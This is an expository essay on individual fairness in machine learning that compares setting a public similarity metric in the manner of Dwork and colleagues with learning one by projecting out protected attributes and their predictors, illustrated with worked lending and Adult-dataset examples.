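# Learning similarity metrics for individual fairness by projecting out protected attributes and predicted group membership

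## Individual fairness and the distance it depends on

Individual fairness requires a model that makes decisions about people to give similar outcomes to those who are similar for the purpose of the decision. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave the idea its usual mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness*, using lending, university admissions and online advertising as examples. That form depends on a task-specific distance between people, called the fair metric, which is small when two people should get the same treatment. The definition doesn't specify how to measure this distance, and this has limited the use of individual fairness. According to *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), practitioners dismissed it as impractical because few tasks had a widely accepted metric. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual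 and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, still find it underrepresented in real deployments.

### Groups and individuals

The more common fairness standards compare groups. Statistical parity requires every group to receive each outcome at the same rate, so a bank that approves 60 per cent of the men who apply must also approve 60 per cent of the women. A second standard, equal true positive rates, applies only to people for whom the good outcome would have been correct. Among applicants who would repay, the bank must approve the same share of each group.

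A lender can satisfy one of these two criteria and fail the other. Suppose 80 of 100 male applicants and 50 of 100 female applicants would repay, and the bank approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not, whatever their sex. The true positive rates match, but the bank approves 76 men and 55 women, so statistical parity fails. American lenders monitor such differences in approval rates. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in the field. Several described tests built on adverse impact ratios, which divide one group's approval rate by another's (here 55/76, or 0.72).

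Group rates are easy to compute once the groups are known, but equal rates still allow a lot of bad treatment. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that satisfies statistical parity but deliberately picks unqualified members of a protected group, to build a poor record that will "justify" turning the group away later. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes a company that, without malice, hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The second group then appears to perform worse.

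Individual fairness compares people one to one. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) is motivated by the Apple Card controversy, in which critics alleged that an algorithm gave vastly different outcomes to spouses with identical assets and similar credit scores. Critics can make this complaint without comparing group averages, but they must assume that the spouses were alike in everything that matters for credit.

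Dwork and colleagues express the requirement as a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast a function may change. Write h(x) for the outcome that the model gives to person x. For every pair of people x and x',

distance between h(x) and h(x') ≤ L × d(x, x'),

where d is the fair metric and L is a fixed number, often 1. If the outcome is a probability of approval, the distance on the left is just the gap between the two probabilities.

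Suppose a model gives two loan applicants approval probabilities of 0.70 and 0.55, a gap of 0.15. Let L be 1, so the gap may not exceed the distance between the applicants. A metric that counts only income and repayment history puts them 0.10 apart, and the model breaks the condition. A metric that also counts how long each has stayed in one job puts them 0.30 apart, and the model passes for this pair. The result changes only because the second metric counts job tenure. Whether job tenure should count is a moral question, and anyone who chooses a metric has to answer it before checking the inequality.

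Changing L does not remove the dependence on the metric, because setting L to 3 under the first metric has the same effect as tripling every distance. When L is 1, a metric that puts two people one unit apart places no limit on how differently a model may treat them, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. A model that gives everybody the same probability satisfies the condition under any metric, so the condition has to be combined with some measure of how useful the decisions are.

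The right distance also depends on the task. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who differ in most respects but may have a similar risk of stroke. A metric for stroke prediction could place them close together, but a metric for hiring warehouse staff need not.

Individual fairness does not guarantee statistical parity. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which a protected group makes up 10% of the population, and a metric that follows something like credit scores splits everyone into two clusters that are far apart. The low-credit cluster contains 90% of the protected group and an equal number of other people, who make up only 10% of the rest of the population. A lender can therefore show the worse loan offer to the whole low-credit cluster without violating the Lipschitz condition, even though 90% of the protected group would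 see it, compared with 10% of everyone else.

They also prove that, with L = 1 and no distance greater than 1, the largest gap in acceptance rates that an individually fair model can open between two groups equals the "earthmover" distance between them. This is the smallest average distance one would have to move the members of one group to make them match the other. Individual fairness therefore guarantees parity only when the metric places the groups close together. A lender can instead equalise approval rates by setting a separate score threshold for each group, but as Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out, it will then treat near neighbours from different groups differently.

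### Proxies, and people at distance zero

Deleting the gender column and measuring distance on the remaining features does not keep gender from affecting a decision, because other features carry the same information. A feature or combination of features that does so is a proxy. For example, an address is enough for redlining, the denial of financial services to particular neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of colour. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations among the common proxies in lending, and adopts from earlier work a distinction between simple proxies, which are single features, and complex ones, which are sets of features that reveal the group only together.

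Complex proxies are harder to catch. *Classification* gives the example of web browsing. When it was written, a visit to Pinterest was slightly more likely to come from a woman. That signal is far too weak to identify anyone, but a browsing history contains many such signals, and they add up. The lenders in Black and colleagues' interviews often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, but a list that grades each variable separately doesn't cover combinations.

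Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much information about group membership the other features contain in several standard datasets. They trained a simple classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.93 for gender in Adult (a widely used dataset for predicting income), 0.79 for age in a German credit dataset, and 0.69 for race in COMPAS (a dataset on reoffending).

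To show what a model can do with that information, they then changed every favourable label for the disadvantaged group in the training data to an unfavourable one, and trained models without the protected attribute. On Adult, the gap in true positive rates between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.55. On COMPAS, where the proxies are weaker, the gap between the racial groups hardly changed (0.17 before, 0.15 after). Removing the sex column did little to protect women in Adult because the model could infer sex from the other features.

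A fair metric therefore has to ignore some real differences in the data. For example, in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) trained a model to score words as positive or negative in tone. They wanted it to score all personal names alike, so they set the fair distance between any two names to zero. They call two inputs at a small fair distance "comparable" rather than "similar" because they may still differ in ways that should not matter, such as race or gender.

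In strict mathematical usage, a metric is never negative, is the same in both directions, obeys the triangle inequality (going by way of a third point is never shorter), and equals zero only between a point and itself. A pseudometric is the same except that two different points may also be at distance zero. Most fair metrics are pseudometrics, though they are still called metrics. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this loose usage in a footnote, where they require only that the distance be non-negative, symmetric, and zero from a person to themselves.

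If two people are at distance zero, the right-hand side of the Lipschitz condition is zero whatever L is, so the model must give them exactly the same outcome. By the triangle inequality, if A is at distance zero from B and B is at distance zero from C, then A is at distance zero from C. A few harmless-looking judgements that two people are interchangeable can therefore imply another that nobody would have made directly.

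### The geometry in two dimensions

A model receives each person as a feature vector, which is a list of numbers. If the two features are income and length of credit history, each person is a point on a plane. Dollars and years are different units, so analysts usually standardise each feature first by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose incomes average $50,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, and credit histories average 12 years with a standard deviation of 5. An applicant with an income of $70,000 and 17 years of credit history is then at (1, 1), and one with $50,000 and 7 years is at (0, −1). They differ by (1, 2), so the straight-line distance between them is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24.

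The Mahalanobis distance generalises this. Its square is

(x − x')^T S (x − x'),

where the superscript T turns the column of differences into a row and the matrix S sets how much each direction counts. *Black Loans Matter* (2020), which applies such metrics to lending, describes the matrix as controlling which features to ignore or amplify. If S has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the result is the ordinary distance, 2.24. With 1 and 0 on the diagonal, credit history drops out and the two applicants are 1 apart. With 4 and 1, differences in income count double and the distance is 2.83. Entries off the diagonal let the distance depend on combinations of features.

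S only has to be positive semi-definite, meaning that no squared distance is negative. If some direction gets a weight of zero, the distance is a pseudometric. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* that choosing S is equivalent to choosing a linear map, which can stretch, rotate or flatten the space, and then measuring ordinary distance.

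In classical statistics, S is the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.8, a difference of (1, 1) is consistent with that correlation and gives a distance of 1.05, while (1, −1) goes against it and gives 3.16. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) uses this version to test COMPAS for individual fairness because real attributes are correlated. But the covariance matrix only describes how unusual a difference is, which may not match how relevant it is to the decision.

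Orthogonal projection removes a direction from a difference v. It splits v into a part along a chosen arrow u, of length 1, and a part at right angles to u, and keeps only the second part. The part along u is (u·v)u, where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and the difference between the applicants is v = (1, 2), then u·v is 2.2 and the part along u is (1.32, 1.76). Subtracting this from v leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has length 0.40. Ignoring differences along u therefore reduces the distance between the two applicants from 2.24 to 0.40.

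Logistic regression can supply such an arrow. It predicts a yes-or-no property by computing a weighted sum of the features, z = w·x + b, and turning it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Sharma notes that length of credit history can be a proxy for age. Suppose a lender fits a logistic regression to predict whether an applicant is over 40 and gets the weights w = (0.9, 1.2), with b = 0. The applicant at (1, 1) has z = 2.1 and a predicted probability of 0.89, and the one at (0, −1) has z = −1.2 and a predicted probability of 0.23.

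The weights can be drawn as an arrow on the page, pointing the same way as (0.6, 0.8). A step in that direction raises the predicted probability of being over 40 faster than an equal step in any other direction, and a step at right angles to it leaves the probability unchanged. Researchers call a direction sensitive if differences along it should be ignored. The projected metric ignores differences along this direction and in the protected attribute itself. Yurochkin and colleagues draw the simplest case, with a majority on the left of the page and a minority on the right, so that the sensitive direction is horizontal. An ordinary classifier trained on those points does badly on the minority, and moving points horizontally, with almost no vertical change, sharply increases its errors.

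Researchers give four main answers to the question of where a fair metric should come from. Dwork and colleagues expect the metric to be public and open to discussion and revision, typically imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. Yurochkin and colleagues compute it from data by projecting out the protected attributes and the directions that predict them. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, derives it from the judgements of a human fairness arbiter, and Olson and colleagues derive it from experts' answers to questions of the form "is this person more like that one or the other?" The fourth, sceptical answer is that no source is adequate, and *Towards Fair Predictions* cites a 2021 critique by Fleisher for the worry that differing evaluations of similarity bring bias and human error into the metric.

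## The case for a metric set in public

Dwork and colleagues start by distrusting the company that makes the decision. Their motivating example comes from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article about x+1, a tracking network that collected data on people's browsing, location and shopping and sorted them into 66 market segments. One segment, "White Picket Fences", contained people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show first-time visitors to its website. The article raised concerns about steering, the illegal practice of guiding minorities towards worse credit offers.

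A lender that chose its own definition of similarity could pick one that its existing practice already satisfied. Dwork and colleagues therefore want a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the metric. Ideally, the metric would capture the ground truth about how alike two people are for the purpose of the decision. Where nobody knows the truth, they accept the best approximation that society can agree on, and they cite John Rawls for the tradition of keeping such standards public and open to revision. They also point out that institutions already use metrics of a kind. Lenders use credit scores, and some colleges combine grades and test scores into one number. Their proposal would make these metrics public.

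### What the regulator sets and what the lender keeps

In the proposal, a trusted data owner (x+1 in the example) holds the personal data and assigns people to outcomes, while the vendor (Capital One) supplies a loss function, which gives the vendor's loss from each outcome for each person. The vendor can put anything it likes into this function, including its own market research. Two advertisers can use the same metric of creditworthiness even if one wants customers with good credit and the other sells a product for people with poor credit.

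The data owner then looks for the assignment that costs the vendor least among those that satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Write p(a | x) for the probability that person x gets outcome a. The problem is to

minimise the average over all people x of Σ p(a | x) × loss(x, a), summed over the outcomes a,

subject to D(x, x') ≤ d(x, x') for every pair of people,

where D(x, x') is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's outcome probabilities. With only two outcomes, D is the gap between their chances of approval. The objective and the constraints are all linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

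Suppose the metric puts applicants A and B 0.3 apart, so their chances of approval can differ by at most 0.3. A lender that would lose 2 by declining A and 1 by approving B would, without this constraint, approve A and decline B. Under the constraint, it minimizes its expected loss, at 0.7, by approving A for certain and B with probability 0.7. A more cautious lender, which would lose 1 by declining A and 2 by approving B, does best by declining B for certain and approving A with probability 0.3. Both lenders obey the same metric, but B's chance of a loan is 0.7 with the first and zero with the second. The metric limits how differently a lender can treat two people but lets the lender decide how generous to be overall.

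The lottery is essential because a lender that could only give each person a definite yes or no would have to treat any two people either identically or oppositely. A distance of 0.3 would then have the same effect as a distance of zero.

Dwork and colleagues also show that the guarantee still holds after later processing. If the data owner's assignment to segments satisfies the condition, so does any decision the vendor bases on the segment alone. Capital One could choose any card for each segment, and nobody would have to inspect the choice. The constraint also rules out what they call reverse tokenism, in which a bank rejects one outstanding applicant from outside the protected group so that it can point to that person if accused of discrimination. The bank would have to treat that applicant's near neighbours in much the same way.

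This requires a distance for every pair of people, or about 50 million distances for 10,000 applicants. The program also covers only the people in the data, so the data owner needs another way to extend the solution to newcomers.

### How large a gap the metric permits

With a public metric, anyone who has data on the population can work out how unequally a lender could treat two groups before the lender has built a model. The Earthmover theorem gives the answer. Write bias(S, T) for the largest gap that an individually fair classifier can open between groups S and T, and d_EM(S, T) for the Earthmover distance between them. In full, the theorem (number 3.3 in *Fairness Through Awareness*) is:

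bias(S, T) ≤ d_EM(S, T), with equality if no two people are more than 1 apart.

The distance d_EM treats each group as a pile of earth with a total weight of 1, spread over its members' points. A transport plan specifies how much earth to move from each point x to each point x' to turn the first pile into the second. Each plan has a total, which is the sum of the amounts moved, each multiplied by d(x, x'). d_EM is the smallest total of any plan.

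A transport plan pairs members of S with members of T, which gives the upper bound. Within each pair, outcomes differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the gap between the groups is at most the average distance over the pairs. The plan with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit. For the other direction, Dwork and colleagues use the fact that finding the most biased fair classifier and finding this plan are dual linear programs, which have the same optimal value. The restriction to distances of at most 1 matters because two groups five units apart would have an Earthmover distance of 5, while two rates can never differ by more than 1.

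In the loan example, the gap can get very large. With S as the protected group, a population of 1,000 divides as follows.

| | Members of S | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-credit cluster | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| High-credit cluster | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Let the distance be 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. S has 0.9 of its weight in the low-credit cluster, and everyone else has 0.1 of theirs there. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving 0.8 of the weight across a distance of 1, so the Earthmover distance is 0.8. A lender reaches this limit by showing the worse loan to everyone in the low-credit cluster and no one else.

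If the regulator had put the clusters 0.25 apart, the Earthmover distance would be 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and no compliant lender could create a gap wider than that. A regulator that sets distances therefore also sets how much disparity to tolerate, even if it doesn't intend to.

Dwork and colleagues describe how a hostile vendor could exploit a gap of 0.8, even though such a gap may look defensible when it reflects ability to repay. The vendor replaces the worse loan offer with an insulting message meant to drive customers away. It loses 90 of its 100 potential customers in S and only 90 of the other 900. The metric permits this because everyone in the low-credit cluster gets the same message.

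### Adjusting the metric

Adding statistical parity as a further constraint doesn't work well here. If all of S were in the low-credit cluster, parity would require the lender to treat that cluster, on average, like everyone outside S. Everyone in the cluster must get the same treatment, so the remaining solutions give the whole population nearly the same odds. Dwork and colleagues propose two alternatives.

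One option is to keep the metric but drop the hard constraint on pairs with one person in each group. The data owner matches each member of S to a random member of the other group, keeping the distances between matches as short as possible, and gives them the match's treatment. In the loan example, each low-credit member of S would get a high-credit match with probability 8/9. If the lender treats everyone else as before, 90 per cent of each group sees the better loan. The condition still holds within S and within the rest of the population. It fails badly across the groups, because a low-credit applicant outside S never sees the better loan, while a low-credit member of S, who is identical under the metric, sees it with probability 8/9.

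The other option is to change the metric itself. Dwork and colleagues connect this to one philosophy of affirmative action, which holds that the original metric misses potential that people have not been able to develop because of unequal access to resources. One of the strongest members of S should then count as similar to one of the strongest members of T, even if their records differ. Distances within each group can stay as they are. Formally, the goal is a new metric d' that is as close as possible to d while keeping the Earthmover distance between S and T under d' small.

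Some American colleges have done something like this by adding points to the SAT scores of applicants from disadvantaged groups. The SAT runs from 400 to 1600, so let the distance between two applicants be the difference in their scores divided by 1,200. Suppose the distribution of scores in S is the same as everyone else's but shifted down by 120 points. The Earthmover distance between the groups is then 0.1. Adding 120 points to every score in S reduces this distance to zero, and any college that obeys the adjusted metric must admit both groups at the same rate. An applicant from S who scored 1280 is then at distance zero from an applicant outside S who scored 1400, and at distance 0.1 from one who scored 1280.

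Someone who thinks the original scores measured merit correctly will regard that last distance as an injustice, and mathematics cannot settle the disagreement. Dwork and colleagues describe their method as agnostic about whether the metric is correct, and it enforces the adjusted metric just as strictly as the original. This is a good reason to debate the metric in public, but it also means the proposal depends heavily on one side winning that debate.

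### The missing metric, and a reply from sampling

The main objection to the proposal is the lack of accepted metrics. Dwork and colleagues admitted in 2011 that justifying access to one was among the most challenging aspects of their framework. According to Olson and colleagues, the problem persists even in personalised medicine, where adjusting results by group would defeat its purpose. Researchers who need a metric for an experiment often use whichever is convenient. For example, *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) acknowledges that choosing a metric takes deep knowledge of the domain, then uses Euclidean distance "for simplicity".

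Dwork and colleagues suggested that machine learning might supply distances between people in the same group, and that human experts could then place members of one group among the members of the other whom they most resemble. They also asked how few questions an expensive panel of experts would need to answer to give a good approximation of the right metric.

*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) uses a panel's scores for a random sample of pairs and does not try to recover the metric. The scores may be noisy as long as they are right on average. The metric can be arbitrarily complicated and may even depend on information the learning algorithm is not given, such as a protected attribute that the law keeps out of the model.

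A sample cannot protect every pair, so Kim and colleagues protect sets of pairs. They call their condition metric multifairness. It starts from a collection C of "comparison sets", each of which is a set of pairs of people, for instance all pairs of self-employed homeowners from two different districts. For every set in C, the model must satisfy

average gap in predictions ≤ average fair distance + τ,

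where τ is a small tolerance. The learning algorithm checks at each step whether the model violates the condition on any set. If it does, the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce that violation, and otherwise it adjusts the model to predict better. At the end it averages the versions that passed.

The number of scored pairs it needs grows roughly as

log(|C| / δ) / (γτ²),

where |C| is the number of comparison sets, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ is the smallest share of the sampled pairs that any set may contain. Because of the logarithm, protecting more sets is cheap. With δ at 0.05, going from a thousand sets to a million takes only about 70 per cent more pairs. Precision costs more, since halving τ quadruples the number. Kim and colleagues also prove that the logarithmic dependence is close to the best possible: an algorithm that uses many fewer samples must give nearly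 useless predictions. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because each step involves a search through C for a violation, and they show that for some collections no efficient shortcut exists, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

The protection this gives depends on C. If C contains only broad comparisons between two racial groups whose average credit differs a lot, the average distance is large, and a model can favour everybody in the first group, including its unqualified members, over the qualified members of the second. To prevent this, C needs sets that pick out the qualified people in both groups. Kim and colleagues recommend using every set that a simple rule can describe, such as a short decision tree or a combination of a few yes-or-no features.

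Even then, the guarantee for individuals is loose. If the average distance in a comparison set is at most ε, then for any fraction p, at least 1 − p of the pairs have a gap in predictions no larger than their distance plus (ε + τ)/p. With ε = 0.02, τ = 0.03 and predictions on a scale from −1 to 1, the gap for 90 per cent of the pairs can exceed their distance by up to 0.5, a quarter of the scale. The result sets no limit for the other 10 per cent. Someone refused a loan that a near-identical neighbour got may be in that 10 per cent, or in a group too small or too oddly shaped for C to include.

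Kim and colleagues described their results as theoretical and left experiments to others. Their method answers the practical objection that nobody can write down 50 million distances. But it doesn't supply the authority that the original proposal relied on, because somebody still has to choose the panel. If the panel's scores share a prejudice, the model will satisfy the condition with that prejudice built in.

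### What regulators had published by 2026

As of late 2026, no regulator or standards body appears to have published a task-specific similarity metric. Published standards mostly cover group measures or procedure.

American law comes closest in principle to a metric set in public. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, trace individual fairness to a 1920 Supreme Court decision, which read the Equal Protection Clause as a direction to treat all similarly situated people alike. Courts decide in public who is similarly situated, one case at a time. In 1977, the Supreme Court held that a man tried after its 1972 *Furman* decision was not similarly situated to prisoners whose earlier death sentences the state had commuted. But Nguyen and colleagues did not find the same idea in statutes and regulations on tools that predict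 reoffending. They found only rules about groups and about which features a tool may use. California's law, the most detailed they found, requires figures on risk levels and accuracy by race, gender and type of offence, but does not address comparisons between individuals. In a follow-up academic experiment with 234 participants, *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) tried to establish which demographic features a similarity function should ignore, which would be one part of a metric.

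The technical standards are further from setting a similarity metric. The fairness measures that ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) lists by name, such as demographic parity and equalized odds, all compare groups. The engineering association IEEE (2025) published a standard that defines widely used fairness metrics and explains how to calculate them, but its summary mentions no similarity metric for any particular task. An earlier IEEE standard (2024) covers processes such as choosing validation data. In India, IntelliCom Lab's auditing tool, built to comply with the Telecommunication Engineering Centre's fairness standard, computes its measures across protected groups.

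Singapore's financial regulator issued fairness principles and then convened a consortium of more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms to put them into practice. Gradient Institute was a core member of the consortium, and its *Assessing AI fairness in finance* says the principles give no guidance on which fairness measure to use.

The European Union's AI Act relies on technical standards, and the one on bias was still a draft in November 2026. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, attributes part of the difficulty to disagreement, even among technical experts, about what bias is. The German standards body, DIN, lists the draft as *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). The draft's abstract includes bias that is unwanted by the system's provider and deployer "according to their specification". Under that wording, the companies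 specify which bias is unwanted, but Dwork and colleagues wanted an outside body to set the standard because they did not trust the vendor to do it.

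## The case for projecting out protected attributes and predicted group membership

Without a published metric, a lender or researcher has to build one. Yurochkin and colleagues build theirs from a list of attributes that should make no difference. Two loan officers might disagree about how many years in a job make up for a missed payment, but they may still readily agree that an applicant's gender should not count. The metric then ignores gender, and a regression is used to find the other features that correlate with it.

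People have to specify much less to project out protected attributes and predicted group membership than to define a full metric. A Mahalanobis matrix for 40 features has 820 separate entries, while a list of protected attributes fits in a sentence.

Researchers who study discrimination in hiring already rely on this kind of judgement. In a correspondence study, the investigator edits résumés by replacing names common among white applicants with names more common among African Americans, then checks whether the edited résumés fare worse. The investigator only has to judge that the name should not matter, not how similar a nurse with five years' experience is to one with eight. MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *SenSR* (2019), a plain-language account of the method, uses the same example of equally qualified applicants with different names.

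Yurochkin and colleagues support the premise with examples like these, not surveys. It is easy to accept for gender and race but harder further down the list. To account for proxies, the construction ignores both the gender column and the combination of other features that best predicts gender. Someone can firmly believe that gender should not affect a loan decision and still object to ignoring a combination of work experience and weekly hours.

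### From a gender predictor to a distance

Yurochkin and colleagues built the metric on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. They dropped everyone with missing data, which left 45,222 people. They standardised age, years of education, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses, and turned categories such as occupation and marital status into columns of zeros and ones. Gender and race (white or non-white) each had one column. The processed data has about 40 columns, and building the metric from it takes five steps.

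1. Set the gender column to zero for everybody. With the column left in, a regression that predicts gender would put most of its weight there, and the weights would reveal little about proxies.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts gender from what remains. With g equal to 1 for one gender and 0 for the other, this means finding the weights w that minimise

   average of [log(1 + e^(w·x)) − g(w·x)] + γ‖w‖,

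   where ‖w‖ is the length of w and γ is 0.1.
3. Call the resulting weight vector w_g. Add two unit vectors, e_g and e_r, which have a 1 in the gender and race columns respectively and zeros elsewhere.
4. Put the three vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A, and compute P = A(A^T A)^(−1)A^T. Multiplying a difference between two people by P gives the part of it that lies in the sensitive subspace.
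5. Set d(x, x')² = (x − x')^T (I − P)(x − x'), where I is the matrix that leaves every difference unchanged.

The term γ‖w‖ in the second step is a regularisation penalty on long weight vectors. The regression on Adult needs it because a few columns almost determine gender. Almost everyone recorded as a husband is a man, so an unpenalised regression could keep improving its fit by making the weight on that column very large. The length of w_g does not otherwise affect the metric, because P depends only on the direction of w_g.

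A smaller case shows what the formula does. Suppose each applicant has three features, gender, experience and weekly hours, with the last two standardised, and the regression gives w = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The sensitive subspace consists of all combinations of w and the gender vector (1, 0, 0). The matrix I − P is then

| | Gender | Experience | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Experience | 0 | 0.64 | −0.48 |
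| Hours | 0 | −0.48 | 0.36 |

and the distance simplifies to

d = |0.8 × (difference in experience) − 0.6 × (difference in hours)|.

In this population, one gender tends to have both more experience and longer hours, so a difference in which both rise together looks like a difference in gender. The minus sign makes the two terms cancel in that case.

| Difference (gender, experience, hours) | Ordinary distance | Gender column deleted | Projected metric |
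|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.4 |

The second row shows why the projection is needed. A man and a woman whose difference is (1, 0.6, 0.8) differ in gender and in exactly the combination of experience and hours that predicts it. Deleting the gender column leaves them 1 apart, so a model with L = 1 could approve one and refuse the other. The projected metric puts them at distance zero, so an individually fair model must give them the same outcome.

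After the projection, two applicants who differ only by one unit of experience are 0.8 apart, and two who differ only by one unit of hours are 0.6 apart. The distance shrinks more for hours because hours predict gender more strongly. If one applicant has one unit more experience but one unit fewer hours than another, the distance between them barely changes, from 1.41 to 1.4, because that combination is only weakly related to gender.

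### What the metric decides by default

Differences along w are removed however large they are. A difference of (0, 3, 4) also lies along w, so two applicants are at distance zero even if one has experience three standard deviations higher and hours four standard deviations longer. The metric came from a judgement about men and women, but under it a model also cannot distinguish two women who differ only along w.

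*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) uses the metric to compute how differently a neural network can treat any two people within a given fair distance of each other. In each direction, the two people can differ by at most that distance divided by the square root of the direction's weight. A sensitive direction has zero weight, so only the range of the data limits how much they can differ in it.

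The loss is smaller with more features. The example removes one of the two directions that remain after gender, but the Adult metric removes only three of about 40, two of which are the gender and race columns. If the difference between two people is equally likely to point in any direction, removing three of 40 directions reduces their squared distance by 7.5 per cent on average, and so the distance itself by only about 4 per cent. For most pairs, then, the projected metric nearly equals ordinary straight-line distance.

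That is reassuring about lost information, but it weakens the claim to have avoided the hard question. The matrix I − P gives weight 0 to every sensitive direction and weight 1 to every direction at right angles to them. Once the sensitive part is removed, a standard deviation of capital losses counts as much as a standard deviation of education, and nobody has argued that it should. People have to agree only on what to ignore, so most of the metric's weights are set by default.

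The defaults also depend on units. If an analyst records the hours in the example in half standard deviations, every difference in hours doubles and, ignoring the penalty, the regression's weight on hours halves, so w becomes (0, 0.6, 0.4). The man and woman who differed by (1, 0.6, 0.8) now differ by (1, 0.6, 1.6), and the distance between them under the new metric is 1.0 instead of 0, although neither the people nor the predictions of gender have changed. Standardising every column would fix the units by convention, but Yurochkin and colleagues standardised only the continuous ones. A category that covers a tenth of the population has a standard deviation of 0.3, so standardising its column would make membership count as a difference of more than three standard deviations.

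The metric also does not bring every obvious pair of equals together. Someone who thinks gender should not affect predicted income will probably also want a husband and a wife with otherwise identical records to get the same prediction. Their records differ by 1 in the "husband" column and by −1 in the "wife" column, so their ordinary distance is 1.41 when the gender column is ignored. Suppose w_g, scaled to length 1, has entries of 0.6 and −0.5 in those columns, with the rest of its length spread over other features. The projection removes the part of the difference along w_g, which has length 1.1, and leaves a distance of √(2 − 1.21), or 0.89. Because it removes only a single weighted mixture of all the proxies, a large part of any one proxy can survive. Yurochkin and colleagues note that their sensitive directions do not directly use the husband and wife columns, so they use such pairs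 to test whether the trained model's fairness carries over.

An analyst who wants the husband and wife at distance zero can add the difference between the two columns to A as another direction. Yurochkin and colleagues allow this, saying that sensitive directions may come from an expert as well as from data. Each addition is an explicit judgement that something should not matter, and a regulator could publish the list with the regression recipe. That would recover part of what Dwork and colleagues wanted from a public metric. A lender that fits the regression privately has more discretion, because it chooses the features, the units and the penalty.

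### Race has no predictor of its own

The sensitive subspace in the Adult metric includes the gender and race columns and a predictor of gender, but no predictor of race (w_r). Yet 14 per cent of the people in the data are non-white, and 15 per cent of them earn at least $50,000, compared with 26 per cent of white people.

The race column also remains among the features that predict gender, so w_g may have an entry there. This is harmless because e_r is in the subspace, so the projection removes the column anyway. But the Adult metric leaves out a predictor of race, so it does little about proxies for race. If two people of different races also differ in the education and occupation that go with race in this population, the metric counts those differences in full, except where they overlap with the predictor of gender.

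The general procedure that Yurochkin and colleagues give in an appendix would also have produced a predictor for race. This would have required fitting a second regression and removing one more direction.

### Several groups

A logistic regression handles only two groups. For k groups, Yurochkin and colleagues use softmax regression, which gives every group l its own weight vector a_l and its own constant b_l. The predicted probability that a person with features x belongs to group l is

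exp(a_l·x + b_l) / [exp(a_1·x + b_1) + … + exp(a_k·x + b_k)].

The columns of A are now a_1, …, a_k, and the metric is again the Mahalanobis distance with S = I − P. For a numerical protected attribute, such as age, a suitable regression replaces the softmax. Benussi and colleagues use this method on four datasets. One describes communities, and its protected attributes are the percentages of residents who are Black, white, Asian and Hispanic, so they use linear regressions instead of the softmax. When there are several protected attributes, they fit a separate model for each and stack all the weights into one matrix.

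Adding the same vector c to every a_l in the softmax formula multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by e^(c·x), which cancels, so the predicted probabilities do not change. The data therefore determine the weights only up to a common added vector, even though the span of the weights depends on c.

Suppose there are two groups and two features, with a_1 = (0.6, 0.8) and a_2 = (−0.6, −0.8). Both vectors lie on one line, so the metric ignores that direction and keeps the perpendicular one. Adding c = (0.8, −0.6) to both gives (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −1.4). The model's predicted group probabilities stay the same for everyone, but the two vectors now span the whole plane. The metric then puts everyone at distance zero from everyone else, so an individually fair model would have to give everyone the same outcome.

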